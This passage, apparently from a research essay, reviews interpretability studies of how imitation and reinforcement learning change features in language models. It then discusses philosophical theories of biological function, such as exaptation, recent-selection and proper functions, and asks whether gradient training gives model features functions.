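This ratio is 0.5 for a fully shared entry and 1 for an entry found only in the trained model. Most entries were near 0.5 after either kind of training. But imitation also produced many entries above 0.8 and some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few. The three-model crosscoder showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that imitation adds many specialised features and that reinforcement learning mostly reweights shared ones.

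Shi and colleagues' crosscoders could produce the artefacts that Minder and colleagues described, because the training loss penalizes the lengths of the directions and the ratio is computed from those same lengths. Shi and colleagues report no check for falsely labelled entries. The artefacts probably don't explain the whole contrast, since the study applied the same procedure to both kinds of training, but they could exaggerate it by making entries that became moderately stronger look completely new.

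Shi and colleagues attribute the differences solely to the kind of training, but they also used a learning rate fifty times higher for imitation (0.00005) than for reinforcement learning (0.000001). Zhu and colleagues found that much of the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning's weight changes disappeared at a higher learning rate. Some of the difference in how the two methods change features might disappear as well.

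Shi and colleagues also followed the 50 most model-specific entries through training. The list settled early under imitation but kept changing until near the end under reinforcement learning. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, so if reinforcement learning produces few strongly specific entries, small random differences between crosscoders could reorder the list.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in Qwen3-14B. Its authors, who assembled the problems that Shi and colleagues used, measured how far the average internal state moved along the two directions in which states varied most, without using a crosscoder. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with imitation of a teacher's long reasoning. On tasks such as conversation and following instructions,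 the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 53.2 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 with imitation. The size of the shift therefore did not explain why only the model trained by imitation got worse at these tasks.

### Features behind the wider gains

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features that helped reinforcement learning improve performance outside mathematics. They took the questions from five sets that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, then selected the features that were more active in the trained model on all five sets. They found 50 such features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

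Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions. Raising them to a fixed high value made the base models succeed on 12.5 to 55.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the base model already has the knowledge and the necessary circuits but does not activate them. On this reading, reinforcement learning would have raised a feature's activity a in the formula a × s, while s was already high in the base model.

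But the way they selected the questions makes both results hard to interpret. On these questions the trained model starts at 100 per cent and the base model at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. If a disturbance makes the base model switch at random to another answer on a four-option question, the model will be right one time in three. The average gains were about 33 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 29 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues found similar effects on two further sets of questions, but selected those in the same way. Raising random features by the same amount would be a useful control, as would testing questions the base model already answers correctly.

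### Changes over time and added features

Two models can share features but use them in a different order. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied this by recording a model's internal state at the end of each sentence of a solution. They compressed each state to a few numbers, z_t, and fitted a model with a small number of regimes, each with its own rule for the next state:

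z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here s is the current regime, and a table gives the probability of moving from each regime to every other. The researchers measured how far these probabilities are from uniform. With two regimes, a model that stays in its current regime half the time scores 0, and one that stays 80 per cent of the time scores 0.3.

Reasoning models had less uniform transitions than their base models in all four pairs. The score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in the smallest pair and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the largest. Persistence (the chance of staying in the same regime) did not always increase, despite the paper's title. It rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but went from 0.78 to 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter pair.

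None of this requires new features. The same two features might alternate at random in a base model but each stay active for several sentences in a reasoning model. Some of the difference may also come from the text, because the models wrote their own solutions and a reasoning model's may have clearer stages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding whole solutions favours persistent regimes, but three of their reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the fourth was QwQ-32B, so their results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning alone. The results do suggest that imitation changes when a model uses its existing features, in addition to creating any new mechanisms.

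Imitation may also leave old features alone while it adds a new one. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that this can happen in a small network. The correct output is a sum of m + 1 features:

y = σ(w₁ · x) + … + σ(w_{m+1} · x)

where σ sets negative values to zero. The network has learned the first m features in pretraining and has one spare neuron with very small weights. During fine-tuning, its output weights adjust much faster than its hidden ones.

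In this setting, a neuron whose weights have length ‖w‖ changes direction at a speed proportional to 1/‖w‖². A shorter neuron gets a larger output weight, which magnifies its gradient by 1/‖w‖. A step of a given size turns a shorter vector through a larger angle, which contributes another factor of 1/‖w‖. A spare neuron of length 0.01 therefore turns about 10,000 times faster than a neuron of length 1, and it can align with the missing feature before the old ones have noticeably moved. The number of examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of old features.

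Early in fine-tuning, the output weights of the old features shift to make up for the missing feature, then return to their original values once the spare neuron has learned it. Anyone who examined the network halfway through would find rerouting that later disappears.

The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to each other and that the input has many more dimensions than there are features, so it provides little direct evidence about language models. But the network in the proof learns from examples of correct outputs, which is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore need not damage old features, and whether it does depends partly on the learning rates.

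### Can reinforcement learning extend what a model can solve?

If reinforcement learning only changes how a model uses its existing abilities, a base model with enough attempts might solve the same problems as the trained one. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and a second problem in 2 per cent, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

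In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their trained versions on pass@k when k is large. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 percentage points.

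Cai and colleagues trace this partly to a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt with reward r gets the training signal

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts at a problem is right, that attempt gets a signal of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the signal is set to zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai and colleagues therefore had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability and trained the model on these before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. A small amount of imitation seems to have supplied solutions that reinforcement learning could make more reliable.

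Zhang and colleagues found a more mixed result. With 256 attempts per problem, their trained model no longer led the base model, solving 61.4 per cent of the AIME problems compared with 61.6 per cent. The hybrid, which took about 4 per cent of its tokens from the trained model, solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices may therefore help solve more problems than it can solve alone, because reinforcement learning also makes its attempts less varied.

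These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Other researchers report that longer, carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve. Both findings are only indirect evidence about features, because a new feature could make a model more reliable without changing its pass@256, and a new combination of old features could let a model solve a problem that the base model never solved.

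### An old direction in a distilled model

Ward and colleagues found that a direction from base Llama-3.1-8B triggers backtracking in its distilled version. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Venhoff and colleagues that distillation installs new mechanisms, especially since Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered nothing for the same two models.

The conflict mostly disappears when we consider which model each group steered. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model, which works only if that model has both a feature for the behaviour and a readout that turns the feature into the behaviour. Ward and colleagues got backtracking only when they steered the distilled model.

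If the base model has the feature but lacks the readout, recovery will be zero. A mechanism that Venhoff and colleagues call new can therefore be an old feature with a new readout.

Low recovery could also mean that the base model lacks the feature or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the training method failed to find a good steering vector. For backtracking, Ward and colleagues' experiment suggests that the readout changed. If so, distillation rerouted this feature more than reinforcement learning seems to reroute features in the other pairs, where steering the base model already produces most of the useful behaviour.

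Backtracking may explain only a little of the low recovery for this pair. About 60 per cent of the hybrid's steering promoted restating the question and two kinds of calculation. Researchers could compute vectors for these behaviours from the base model's states and add them to the distilled model, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking. If the vectors induce the behaviours in the distilled model but not in the base model, the base model probably lacks the readout. If only vectors from the distilled model's states induce them, distillation has probably created new features or revised old ones.

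## How can a biological trait acquire a new function?

An old direction in the distilled Llama model seems to have a new readout, but whether it also has a new function depends on how functions are acquired. Biologists and philosophers have debated this question using traits such as feathers, which may have kept animals warm before they helped birds fly. They agree that feathers are now useful for flight, but disagree about whether flight is their function or only a useful effect. The answer depends on which part of a trait's history determines its function.

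### Exaptation

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses: a feature that natural selection built for the job it now does, and any feature that now helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its origin. Darwin had already noticed a feature that fits only the second sense. Young mammals have unfused skull bones, which help the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skull bones, and they only have to break out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps between the bones come from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them.

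Gould and Vrba reserved "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection shaped for its current use. They coined "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for some other use, or for none, and was later co-opted for its current one.

| Origin of the trait | Name of the trait | Name of its present use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present use | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for another use | Exaptation | Effect |
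| Selection did not directly shape it for any use | Exaptation | Effect |

The last column follows the biologist George Williams, who reserved "function" for what an adaptation does. An effect can be vital without being a function in this sense. For example, mammals may be unable to give birth without the gaps in the skull, but Williams's terminology would class easing birth as an effect of the gaps.

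Gould and Vrba's main example is the feather, whose history they take from a common hypothesis that they do not vouch for. The early bird *Archaeopteryx* had feathers all over its body, but its skeleton suggests that it could fly only in the simplest way. Feathers may therefore have evolved first as insulation. Larger feathers along the arms may then have helped the animal catch insects, and these later proved useful for flight. Selection reshaped the feathers after each change of use, and Gould and Vrba call these later changes secondary adaptations. The basic design of a modern flight feather is therefore an exaptation for flight, while many of its details are adaptations for flight.

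A new function can also arise after a gene is duplicated. Lysozyme is an enzyme that kills bacteria by dissolving their cell walls. In mammals, a duplicate of its gene seems to have changed until it produced a different protein, which helps make the sugar in milk. The original enzyme still kills bacteria, so the new function belongs to the altered copy.

### Does the first use have a special status?

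Even Gould and Vrba say that when selection has rebuilt a trait for a new use, the rebuilt parts have a new function. The harder case is a trait that selection has kept for a new use without rebuilding it. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, argue that such a trait can also be an adaptation for the new use. Biologists want the concept of adaptation to explain why organisms have their traits, which includes why the traits persisted as well as how they arose. Flight is as relevant as warmth to explaining why there are so many feathers in the world.

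Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of angry primates baring their teeth. Darwin suggested that this began as preparation for an attack, or as a display of fighting ability, and later became a signal of anger. Humans rarely fight with their teeth but still bare them because the display signals anger. In Sterelny and Griffiths' view, a trait is an adaptation for every use that helps to explain why it still exists. They think the word "exaptation" is useful mainly for recording the order in which uses appeared.

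This argument is convincing if we name a trait's function to explain why the trait still exists. A biologist who wants to know how the trait got its shape has more reason to single out the earlier selection pressures. But in that case Gould and Vrba's terms describe the origin of the shape, and they don't show that later selection can't create functions.

Sterelny and Griffiths do not count a use as a function until it has affected selection. Suppose a bacterium picks up a piece of DNA from another bacterium and becomes the first organism ever to make a protein that protects it from a certain antibiotic. The protein is useful at once, but its usefulness does not yet explain why any bacterium has it. On a selected-effect theory, resistance becomes the protein's function only after selection has favoured bacteria that have it. On the propensity theory, a trait's functions are whatever it currently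 does that helps the organism survive and reproduce, so resistance is a function from the start.

On a selected-effect theory, a trait acquires a new function once selection acts on a new use of it, even if the trait doesn't become more common. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, describes a population of "Doves", animals that settle disputes by posturing and retreat from any serious attack. "Hawks", which fight and risk injury, then arrive by mutation or migration. Doves become less common but don't disappear, because once there are many Hawks, their injuries outweigh what they gain by fighting. Avoiding injury now explains why there are still Doves, so it has become a function of Dove behaviour even though that behaviour became less common.

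### How recent must the selection be?

If a trait's function depended only on what it was originally selected for, feathers would be for warmth, assuming the usual story is right, and could never acquire the function of flight. Counting all past selection would add flight, but then no trait could ever lose a function. The human appendix, for example, would still have the function of housing bacteria that digest cellulose, although people no longer need it for this. Biologists treat such traits as vestiges, which have lost their functions.

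Griffiths therefore counts only selection within what he calls an evolutionarily significant period. This is long enough for mutations to normally produce the variants needed for a useless trait to start wasting away, as the eyes of many cave animals have. For example, if 10,000 animals are born in each generation and one in 100,000 has a new mutation that damages the trait, a damaged variant appears about once every ten generations. If it takes 100 such variants for the trait to waste away noticeably, the period is about 1,000 generations.

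On this account, a trait has the function F if explaining why the trait still exists requires mentioning that it has done F, and if selection for F took place within that period. Griffiths also counts cases where selection would have taken place if mutations had not been unusually scarce. Much of this selection is maintenance selection, which keeps a trait as it is by removing variants that do worse. Teeth-baring in humans therefore has the function of expressing anger and is vestigial with respect to attack, even though the expression itself hasn't wasted away.

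The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a similar rule in 1994, partly because biologists usually treat what a trait is for and how it evolved as separate questions. The two questions overlap but remain different if a trait's function depends only on recent selection, whereas they would be hard to tell apart if it depended on the trait's whole history.

### Schwartz's objection

Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a trait can be useful for doing F, and can survive unchanged, without any recent selection for doing F. The trait may not have varied, so selection had nothing to act on. Or it may have varied, but selection removed the worse variants because of some other effect of the trait. In both cases, F does not count as a function under the recent-selection rule, even if the organism could not live without it.

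In a hypothetical example of the second case, 1,000 chicks of a bird species hatch with ordinary feathers, and 10 hatch with an inherited variant that is worse for both warmth and flight. Half of the ordinary chicks live to leave the nest, while all 10 variant chicks die of cold. Selection has kept ordinary feathers universal, but the variant's poor flight made no difference because no variant bird ever tried to fly. If all recent variants died the same way, then under the recent-selection rule ordinary feathers are for warmth and not for flight, even though the 500 surviving birds fly every day to find food.

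Now suppose that the nest is warm. Five of the 10 variant chicks leave it, the same proportion as among the others, but all five fly badly and predators catch them. The variant disappears, as before, and the ordinary feathers are the same in both cases, but this time their function is flight rather than warmth. Which function the feathers have therefore depends on when and why a few birds died, which biologists almost never know.

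Schwartz also gives a real example. Researchers bred mice without a gene called Syk, which they believed was crucial to the development of certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its role in blood vessels, since animals without it die before their immune systems matter. However, deleting a gene removes all its effects at once. A milder mutation might damage only the immune role, and selection against that mutation would be selection for the immune role. The experiment shows that Schwartz's scenario is possible, but not that it is true of Syk.

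Missing variation is less of a problem for Griffiths than for Godfrey-Smith. Schwartz points out that selection can reduce variation in an important trait by favouring animals whose development resists mutations. In one experiment with fruit flies, the more a trait mattered to fitness, the less random genetic changes altered it. But if visible variants are ten times rarer, Griffiths' period should be about ten times longer (10,000 generations instead of 1,000 in the example), so it will include older selection. Griffiths' clause about unusual shortages of mutations also helps. Neither the longer period nor the clause helps when selection removed the variants for the wrong reason.

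Recent-selection theorists could accept the consequence, as Godfrey-Smith did when he wrote that if traits persist for other reasons, many claims about function will be false. Schwartz replies that biologists confidently call an organ a heart, a category that depends on its function, without data on recent selection for pumping blood. This is a good objection to an account of what biologists mean by "function", but a weaker one to a theory of what functions are, because a theory can be right about something that people can't yet check. The birds in the example are a problem for both, since we know all the facts about them and the verdict still looks wrong.

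### Continuing usefulness

Under Schwartz's own rule, a trait has function F if selection at some time produced, modified or maintained it because it did F, and if doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. The selection can be ancient, and the recent contribution does not require variation in the trait.

This rule gives the expected answer for the imaginary birds. Feathers are strong for their weight, and tiny hooks hold their strands together in a surface that can support a bird in the air. These details are very hard to explain unless selection favoured some of them for flight at some point. Biologists can be confident of this even if they know nothing about the last thousand generations. The rule also assigns no function to vestiges, such as the eyes of naked mole rats, which once allowed sight but haven't done so recently.

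Schwartz acknowledges that it is difficult to divide an animal into traits. Suppose an old structure stays the same while something next to it changes, and together they do something new. If we count the two as one trait, selection has modified that trait and it has a new function, but if we count them separately, only the part that changed has a new function. Schwartz thinks such cases are uncommon, but a trait that keeps its shape and changes its use is likely to be one of them.

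### Millikan's proper functions

All these rules assume that a trait gets its functions from selection among earlier traits of the same kind. Ruth Millikan's theory, which Schwartz cites as having no time limit, also explains how something that has never existed before can have a function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) roughly defines a "proper function" in two ways. An item has what later writers call a direct proper function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. This is close to a selected-effect function. An item has a derived proper function F if a device with the function F produced it, and such devices normally achieve F by producing items like it.

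The skin of a chameleon illustrates the second alternative. Assume, as Millikan does, that chameleons change colour for camouflage (it may be partly or wholly for signalling to other chameleons). No particular colour is the right one. The mechanism that moves pigment in the skin has the function of producing a relation:

colour of the skin = colour of the background

Millikan calls this a relational proper function. It is also a direct one, because ancestral chameleons survived when their mechanisms produced that relation. When the animal sits on bark of a certain green and brown, its mechanism has the job of producing that green and brown pattern. This is an adapted proper function, which is what the relational function amounts to in a particular place. ("Adapted" has nothing to do with "adaptation" here.)

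The pattern itself has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators. Perhaps no chameleon has ever sat on bark exactly like this, so the pattern may be new and have no history of selection. It still has a function because the mechanism that made it has the function of hiding the animal by making such patterns.

According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, a product inherits a function from its producer only if the producer performs that function by first making the product. A chameleon's pigment mechanism hides the animal by first making a pattern, so the pattern inherits the function of hiding the chameleon. If the mechanism also had an unrelated function, the pattern would not inherit it.

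Roloff also doesn't require the producer to work perfectly, only to make the product in roughly the way it normally does. If the mechanism makes the chameleon's skin too green, the pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon, even though it fails to perform it. Roloff regards this allowance as essential to explaining error. On Millikan's theory, a belief gets its function from the mechanism that forms beliefs, and if only perfectly formed beliefs had functions, no belief could be false.

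In *Biofunctions*, Millikan compares such mechanisms to an adding machine, which is still adding the numbers put into it even when it gives the answer 237 for the first time. Similarly, the chameleon's new pattern does what earlier patterns did, if we describe them all generally enough. A derived function can therefore be new in its details, but it must still fall under the mechanism's existing function. If people began to use the chameleon's colour to identify types of bark, that use would not become a derived function of the pattern.

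### Does learning create functions of its own?

Learning is the most important source of traits that have no evolutionary ancestors. For example, a young sea otter learns what to eat from its mother. On Millikan's account, the learning mechanism has the relational function of making the young otter eat what its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the young otter's new disposition has the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins, even if its sibling species have never eaten them.

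The philosopher Garson argues that some kinds of learning create functions directly. Suppose an infant cries in different ways and finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner. The disposition to make that cry outlasts the others because of its effect, without anything having reproduced. The same can happen to connections between neurons. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or persist longer, than others in a population. Roloff calls functions of the second kind persistence functions.

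Garson's main argument is that the two processes explain the same things. Selected-effect theories appeal to selection because it explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. If a piercing cry persists because it brings the father, that explains why the infant still has the disposition, and the cry can still fail to bring him. Requiring reproduction for a trait to have a function would then be arbitrary.

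The usual objection to this theory is that it implies that rocks have functions. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it wears away. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because one rock's erosion does not affect another's. But rocks in a pile grind each other down, and in a rockfall, an example from the philosopher Peter Schulte, each rock may collide with many others. Garson accepts that the rockfall example calls for a substantive revision of the theory. Restricting functions to things that reproduce does not completely solve the problem either, because clay crystals can reproduce and undergo a kind of natural selection under certain conditions, but biologists do not attribute functions to them.

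Garson is less troubled by conflicting functions. An antibody whose evolved function is to attack foreign particles may acquire the function of attacking healthy tissue through selection within one person's body. Garson accepts this result and points out that older theories also allow conflicting functions, because selection among groups can favour the opposite of what selection among individuals favours.

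Roloff does not reject persistence functions, but disputes that they are needed because derived functions fall short. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau address how minds can represent things that played no part in evolution. Roloff answers that people may have a mechanism whose function is to form concepts of whatever they encounter. When someone first hears of democracy, this mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting information about democracy, so evolution did not need to select for that concept in particular.

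In earlier work, Garson conceded that derived functions could explain this but found them inelegant, because they seem to fill a gap that the main theory should not have had. Roloff replies that they are not a separate theory. Some mechanisms have the function of producing a relation, and "adapted" and "derived" only describe what this involves on a particular occasion. Garson's theory would need the same terms, because a mechanism that survived through persistence could also have a relational function. The sea otter supports this point because it copies its mother and need not try out alternative diets, so competition between dispositions may play no part in what it learns.

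Drugs are the hardest case for Roloff. Normally, when an animal's behaviour leads to something biologically rewarding, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that produced the behaviour. Some drugs cause a release of dopamine without the reward. Garson and Papineau argue that the strengthened connections then have the function of making the animal seek the drug, and that this cannot be a derived function because the learning system was not working in its normal way. Roloff answers that the connections can have derived functions as long as the process is close enough to normal, and that it is here because dopamine strengthened the connections in the usual way and only its source was abnormal.

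This reply shows that the connections can have a derived function, though perhaps not the one Garson and Papineau have in mind. The learning system strengthens connections so that the animal will repeat what it did and be rewarded again. By Roloff's definition, the connections should inherit the later steps of this chain, including the reward. When they lead an animal to a drug that does it no good, they perform only part of their derived function but all of their persistence function, because getting the drug is what strengthened them. A learned trait can therefore have a function under both theories, but when it counts as failing can depend on the theory.

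The two kinds of function may also begin at different times. An item has a derived function as soon as the mechanism produces it, but it gains a persistence function only after it has outlasted its rivals.

### A wing that became a sunshade

The black heron of Africa fishes by standing in shallow water and spreading its wings forward into a canopy, whose shade helps it see small fish. The behaviour seems to be inherited. According to Gould and Vrba, the wings do not appear to differ from those of closely related species that don't hunt this way. The wings therefore acquired a new use without changing shape.

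For Gould and Vrba, the heron's wing is an adaptation for flight and an exaptation for shading, so shading is an effect and not a function. But selection favoured the nervous and muscular changes that make the heron spread its wings for fishing, so helping the bird fish is their function. The wing also has no new function under a rule that counts only original selection, however long herons use it for shade.

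The recent-selection rule alone doesn't settle whether shading is a function of the heron's wing, because selection can maintain a wing without changing it. Suppose some herons inherited wings that were just as good for flight but had gaps that let light through. If these birds caught fewer fish and left fewer offspring as a result, selection has maintained the ordinary wing partly for shading, so shading is now one of its functions. If selection removed wings only because they were bad for flight, shading is not a function, even though the ordinary wing would look the same.

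Schwartz's rule has less of an advantage here than it had with feathers and flight. Shading is presumably important to the heron's survival, but the rule also requires that selection favoured the wing for shading at some time. Schwartz could infer ancient selection for flight from the design of feathers, but an unmodified wing offers no similar evidence because it has no details that only shading would explain. If herons took up this way of fishing only recently, any selection for shading is also recent, and Schwartz's rule will nearly always lead to the same conclusion as Griffiths'. The conclusions can differ if selection maintained the wing for shading long ago but not since. Someone who counted the wing and the posture as a single trait would say that selection had modified it for shading, and under Schwartz's rule that trait would then have the new function.

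Millikan would also give the wing a direct function of shading if selection had maintained it for that. Otherwise the wing fits the narrower sense of "exaptation" that *Biofunctions* recommends, a trait that helps another trait perform its function without having that function itself. Millikan earlier suggested that such traits have proper functions but later decided this was a mistake. Each canopy, however, has shading as a derived function, because the heron's inherited behaviour produces it to shade the water. The wing gets no function from that behaviour, because the behaviour did not produce the wing.

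Garson's broader theory does not change the wing's functions, because the wing does not compete with other wings during the bird's life. If a heron had instead learned by trial and error to shade the water, its disposition to spread its wings would have a persistence function, but the wing still would not. Only a theory that defines function without reference to history, such as the systemic or propensity theory, makes shading a function of the wing as soon as it helps a heron catch fish.

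## Does gradient training give features functions?

The black heron's wing gains the function of shading only if selection has favoured it for shading. Similarly, a feature that post-training has linked to new behaviour gains a new function only if it was selected for that behaviour, but it is less clear that anything in training counts as selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, whereas gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all language models, adjusts one network in a calculated direction. If that difference means gradient descent is not selection, features may have no selected-effect functions, and post-training could not give them new ones.

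### One network and a calculated direction

At each step, gradient descent changes every weight w to

w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would change if w increased slightly. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w is 1. The derivative is −4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 1.4, and further steps take it toward 3. A process more like natural selection would make a hundred copies of the network, change w at random in each, delete the worst copies and duplicate the rest. It would also end up near 3.

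In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as artificial selection and take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights toward lower loss. They don't think this difference matters to theories that base content on function, because both processes set a goal that can be pursued normally or abnormally.

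Selected-effect functions don't seem to require random variation. If mutations had tended to be useful, hearts would still exist because they pump blood. The lack of a population in gradient training is a bigger difficulty, because selected-effect functions depend on what earlier instances of a trait did. A weight of zero does nothing, but gradient descent will increase it if a larger weight would lower the loss. The first step therefore depends on an effect the weight would have, not one it has had, much as an engineer adds a part because it should help. After that, the weight affects the network's output, and later gradients depend on how well the network performs with it. If the weight had raised the loss, training would have reversed the change. Its value after a thousand steps is therefore partly due to its past effects.

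Persistence is harder to explain this way. In animals, mutation tends to erode a useless trait, but a weight that no longer affects the loss stays where it is because its derivative is zero. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient keeps restoring it. In post-training this shrinkage can be tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, an unused weight loses a millionth of its size per step, or about 0.1 per cent in 1,000 steps. The survival of an old link is therefore weak evidence that post-training favoured it.

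Some methods use a population. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes one that randomly changes pretrained weights, tests the resulting versions and combines the predictions of those it selects. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models selection among training recipes. Even someone who thinks functions require a population could find functions here. But these processes keep or discard whole networks or recipes, and a feature shared by all the candidates doesn't affect which ones are kept.

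### Learning that stabilises or recruits

Other theories place fewer requirements on the process that produces functions. Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, as Landau and Keren summarise it, allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, and does not require a population of systems. On this account, a system that learns from feedback develops stable patterns of success and failure, and its internal states acquire content if they reliably help guide the successful behaviour.

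Reinforcement learning fits this description because the model acts and the reward depends on what it did. Pretraining is a less obvious case because the network's predictions don't affect the text it is given next. But training makes better predictions more common, which looks like enough feedback for Shea's account. The account also ties content to success at something, so Landau and Keren question whether it is coherent to ask what a model's states represent without specifying a task.

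In Fred Dretske's 1988 account, a state already indicates some condition in the world before learning, as smoke indicates fire. Learning then makes the state a cause of behaviour because it indicates that condition, and this gives the state the function of indicating it.

Gradient descent can do something very similar. Take the weapons feature from the toy case, and suppose it has no link to refusals yet. For a simple yes-or-no output, supervised training changes the link in proportion to

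Σ a(x) × [y(x) − p(x)]

where a(x) is the feature's activity on text x, p(x) is the model's probability of refusing, and y(x) is 1 if the training example is a refusal and 0 if not. Let the feature have the value 1 on 100 texts and 0 on all others, and let p be 0.5 throughout. If 80 of the 100 examples are refusals, the sum is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30, and the link grows. If only 50 are refusals, the sum is zero and no link forms. The link forms because the feature's activity goes together with the need to refuse.

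On Dretske's account, this kind of rerouting can also be repurposing. The feature stays the same, but learning gives it a function because of what it indicates.

But the sum doesn't determine what that is. It would be the same if the 80 texts called for refusal because they asked for instructions and the weapons were incidental. On Dretske's earlier theory, which Goldstein and Levinstein outline, the answer depends on what information the feature carried at the end of learning. The feature carries the information "weapon" only if a weapon is certain whenever the feature is active. If no recipe with a sharp knife activated the feature during that time, it could have carried this information, and a later response to a recipe would be a mistake. If even one such recipe activated it then, it never carried the information. A network trained on trillions of tokens would find it very hard to meet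 this standard.

### Does this presuppose organised use?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more general objection. Theories of content explain what a state represents, but Wu asks how a physical system comes to have representations at all. Wu counts a state as a representation if it stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards.

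Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes nothing about representation, but argues that it can fix a state's content only if the state already belongs to an organisation that uses it as a guide. Wu thinks a theory of the origin of representation should explain that organisation too. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's account, where a state can acquire its function during the learning period only if a suitable causal architecture is already in place, and in Shea's, which requires a representation to sit within a suitable architecture.

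One reply is that these theories were never meant to explain how such organisations originate. Wu largely agrees, and objects only when someone extends them to do so.

A stronger reply is that the organisation can begin as mere cause and effect. In a network with random starting weights, later layers already take the states of earlier layers as input, although those states don't yet guide anything useful. Training then changes the layers that produce these states and the layers that use them together. We can describe this process without calling any state a representation at the start. In He and colleagues' "is" and "are" example, the information appeared before a readout that could use it.

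Wu could answer that such training produces only "statistical encodings", states tuned to regularities in the data, and that sensitivity to content requires something more. A defender of selected effects would say that the state's history meets this requirement, in that the state has its effect because it occurred together with a certain condition. Wu's third mark of representation is harder to meet. It requires that a failure count as one within the system's own organisation, and in training the loss or reward usually comes from outside the network. But selected-effect theories do not require this mark, so they allow that a frog's signal can be mistaken even if nothing in the frog registers the mistake.

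The objection also matters less for post-training than for pretraining. When post-training begins, later layers already use earlier states in elaborate ways, and the question is whether some of those states gain new functions. The objection would matter more if the base model represented nothing, because post-training would then have to create representations from scratch.

### When responses compete

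Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than supervised learning is, because it favors whichever of the model's own responses receive more reward. The difference is greatest for rare responses, because the model has to produce a response before it can be rewarded for it. Suppose an adjustable number z sets the probability of a response through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and p is 0.001. If the response is a training example, supervised learning pushes z up with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.999. If the response receives a reward of 1 and the only alternative receives 0, the average push from reinforcement learning is p(1 − p), or about 0.001.

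In evolutionary theory, the replicator equation describes how the share p of a type changes when its fitness r differs from the average fitness r̄:

dp/dt = p × (r − r̄)

Now let p be 0.2, with the same rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.2, so

dp/dt = 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16

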